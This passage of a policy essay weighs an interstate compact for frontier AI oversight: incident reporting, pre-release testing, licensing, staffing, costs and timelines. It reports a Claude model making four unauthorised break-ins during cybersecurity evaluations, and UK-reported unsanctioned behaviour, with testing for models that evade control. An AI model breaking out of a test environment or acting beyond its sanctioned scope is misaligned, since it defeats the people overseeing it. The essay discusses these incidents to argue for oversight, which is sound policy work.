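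Anthropic deserves some credit for looking that hard. If a law's reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, a company that never looks has nothing to report. The compact should therefore require developers to keep records of what their models do online and to search them regularly. It could also reduce penalties for incidents that a company finds and reports itself. American aviation regulators do something similar for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

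The most useful change for Philadelphia would be a duty to notify the victim. A developer could have 72 hours after discovering an incident to notify any organisation its model had affected, in any state, and send the commission a copy. The commission would then pass on warnings to governments outside the compact, which would otherwise depend on the developer to warn them voluntarily.

Companies would also give more detail through a confidential channel than in a public report. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It gave less detail about each case for the same reason. Members of Congress have had trouble getting answers. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office repeated a question that Anthropic had not addressed in its earlier reply, about whether anyone at the company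 or at Irregular, an AI security firm, had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July. A commission could demand the network logs and go to court if the company refused.

### Testing models before release

Each legislature joining the compact would have to create a power to test models. Existing definitions in California and Illinois would help a little, because giving a model to somebody mainly for evaluation does not count as "deploying" it. A developer could therefore give the commission an unreleased model without triggering the duty to publish a transparency report.

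Companies may use a model internally for months before they release it. The commission would learn something about these models from the quarterly risk summaries, which would help it choose what to test. But developers write the summaries themselves, and the law lets them propose a different reasonable schedule. The compact should let the commission request access to an internal model whenever a summary or an incident gives it reason to.

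Testing can be dangerous. All four break-ins that Anthropic investigated happened during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions, as is normal in such tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by a Claude model during its testing.

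A state commission could make the same mistake, and it would have less experience and a smaller staff. It would need isolated computers, a separate team to check the isolation before each test, and a duty to report its own accidents. Testing on the developer's premises would reduce the risk of someone stealing the weights, but the developer's employees would control the equipment and might learn what the tests contained.

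The commission would have to decide what to test for, and SB 53 gives little guidance, as a California Assembly analysis noted. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the federal FRONTIER Act. It argues that fixed criteria would soon become misguided or stop applying, so the law should leave technical decisions to outside experts.

That is a good reason not to name tests in a compact, which no member can amend alone. The compact could instead name the dangers, using the list in the definitions of catastrophic risk that all three legislatures have already voted for. The commission would choose the tests and revise them as often as it liked. Even a court that followed *Wertz* would probably accept this arrangement.

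Setting a pass mark is harder, but the commission could avoid it at first. Large developers must already publish the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous. If the commission's tests showed that a model had crossed its developer's own threshold, the state attorney general could ask what the company had done about it. A developer that ignored its framework would face a fine. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk would also bring a fine, unless the developer had acted reasonably and in good faith.

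This gives a joint evaluation some legal force without Congress's consent or a new safety standard. It works poorly against a developer whose framework promises little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The commission could at least publish companies' thresholds side by side, which might embarrass the companies with the laxest ones.

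Skilled evaluators are scarce, and the commission would compete for them with the companies it tested. It could contract some work out to an outside group such as METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic was preparing transcripts for METR when it found its fourth break-in. But the firms that know most about testing often work for developers. A ban on financial ties between auditors and developers, like the one in Illinois, could exclude many of the best candidates if courts read it strictly. The commission would do better to employ a core team and hire contractors only for narrow tasks, barring them from testing a recent client's models.

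Secrecy also limits state evaluators. They need federally classified knowledge to judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon. A 2010 executive order lets federal agencies sponsor security clearances for state officials, but the agencies decide whom to sponsor. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A developer that had promised a federal agency to keep certain test results secret could probably refuse to show them to California.

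The commission could sensibly leave testing models for nuclear risks, and the most sensitive biological and chemical testing, to the federal government. It could concentrate on cyberattacks and on models that evade control, where evaluators can do much of the work without classified material. It could ask the federal testers to state only whether a model had met their standard. If they refused, the commission would have to say openly that it had not examined those dangers.

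### Licensing: delay, votes and relocation

The US government has already shown that it can quickly take a model off the market. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export-control powers to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. LawAI explains that in practice the company had to withdraw the model from the public entirely, and calls the result a de facto licensing regime. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. By August, according to ARI (2026), the administration was regularly blocking releases based on unspecified criteria.

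Developers can therefore no longer argue that licensing is unthinkable in the United States, though they can fairly object to a second licence from the states. A compact licence would have published criteria and a right of appeal, which the federal process seems to lack, but it would still add a review for every model.

The delay depends on how many models need a licence. California's transparency rules cover substantially modified versions as well as new models. If licensing also covered both, and eight large developers each submitted six models a year, the commission would receive 48 a year. If each review took 45 days, about six models would be under review at any time. A team of 40 evaluators could assign six or seven people to each. That seems workable, though a difficult case could disrupt the schedule, as complicated filings have done at the insurance commission.

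Drafters would also have to decide what happens on day 46 if the commission has not ruled. If the developer could release the model, an understaffed commission would approve models by default. If the developer had to keep waiting, it would have a much better claim that the licence was an unlawful prior restraint. The safer legal choice is to let the release go ahead and keep the power to suspend the model later on specific evidence. If the commission also had to justify any refusal quickly in court, the licence would be easier to defend but much weaker.

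If California's commissioner voted to license a model from a San Francisco company and New York's and Illinois's voted to refuse, then under simple majority rule the company could not sell it in California. California's governor would have to defend a decision the state had opposed, and California might well leave the compact. Giving the developer's home state a veto would be worse, because California would then control the commission's decisions on several of the leading companies.

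A refusal could instead apply only in the states that voted for it. The company would sell its model in California but not in New York or Illinois. Each state would keep control of its own market, which would help defend the compact against claims of unlawful delegation and make members less likely to leave. But the commission would no longer issue one licence for all its members, and residents of New York could often use the model through a service based elsewhere. For emergency orders, where a gap in coverage matters more, two votes could bind all three states for 30 days, and any extension would need a hearing.

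A developer could not avoid the compact entirely by relocating. If it moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin, it would still need a licence to offer its models in California. To avoid the compact's obligations altogether, it would have to give up customers in three states that hold roughly a fifth of the country's population. Moving a data centre would achieve even less, since much of the computing already happens outside those states.

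The threat to move could still do a lot of political damage. If a developer left, California would lose jobs and tax revenue, and the commission would lose its strongest claim to inspect the developer's unreleased models. The threat alone could help the developer, because a governor worried about the budget might press the state's commissioner to vote for approval. Incident reporting gives a developer very little reason to leave. Of the three duties, only licensing seems likely to make moving worth the cost, and mainly for a developer that expects to be refused a licence.

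### Staff, money and time

An office that only handled incident reports might need ten people. At $200,000 each, plus $1 million for secure systems and legal advice, it would cost about $3 million a year. This rough estimate is plausible, since the insurance commission spent $3.6 million in 2025 with 19 staff and consultants.

Evaluation costs far more. Forty evaluators at $400,000 each, including benefits and overheads, would cost $16 million. Fifteen lawyers, security staff and administrators would add $3 million, and computing, secure rooms and contractors perhaps $10 million. The total is close to $30 million, about twice what the federal testing centre now gets and less than a third of what the Great American AI Act would authorise for it. Britain started its testing body with £100 million in 2023. A state commission with $30 million could therefore do serious evaluations but could not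 examine everything.

Licensing would add about 20 inspectors, lawyers and hearing officers, and a budget for lawsuits. That might bring the yearly cost to $40 million.

The time needed is harder to estimate. The tax compact took 19 months from its first special meeting to taking effect. The insurance commission accepted its first filings about three years after the first states enacted its compact, and the Metrorail commission took just over three years from the federal deadline notice to certification. Britain moved faster, with its government announcing the funding in April 2023 and the new body publishing test results in May 2024. But ministers didn't need three legislatures to pass the same text to create that body, and developers gave it access voluntarily.

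| Duty | Without consent | With consent | Staff | Yearly cost | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Good | Very good | 10 | $3 million | 1½ to 2 years |
| Model evaluation | Fair | Good | 55 | $30 million | About 3 years |
| Licensing | Poor | Fair | 75 | $40 million | At least 4 years, and longer if developers sue |

Any test the drafters had in mind at the start would probably be useless by the time the states had spent three years building an evaluation team. In January 2026, Anthropic was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and by June the government was restricting the company's Fable 5. At one such step every five months, a developer would go through about seven in three years.

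States could shorten the wait by starting before the compact was ready. New York could expand its office's technical staff in 2027 and invite the other two states to send people, and the compact could later take over the team. Like Metrorail's old oversight committee, this interim arrangement would be unable to compel anyone, but it would give the commission trained staff on its first day.

Incident reporting suits a compact well even without Congress's consent, because states already have the power to require it and would only be sharing that power. Consent would mainly protect the reporting duty from later claims that existing federal law displaced it, and would let one set of rules override conflicting state deadlines.

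Without Congress's consent, a compact rates only fair on evaluations, because the commission would act as each state's agent and a developer could resist a demand for access in one state's courts after another. With consent, the commission could enforce its own demands, which raises the rating to good. It goes no higher because the tests are still unsettled and federal officials would keep the classified ones.

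Licensing is a poor option for a compact without congressional consent. A commission that refused to license a valuable model would face claims based on the Compact Clause, delegation and free speech. Consent would answer the Compact Clause claim and most of the delegation claim. It would not settle whether a licence restrains speech, and the commission would still need a standard for how dangerous a model must be to justify refusing a licence.
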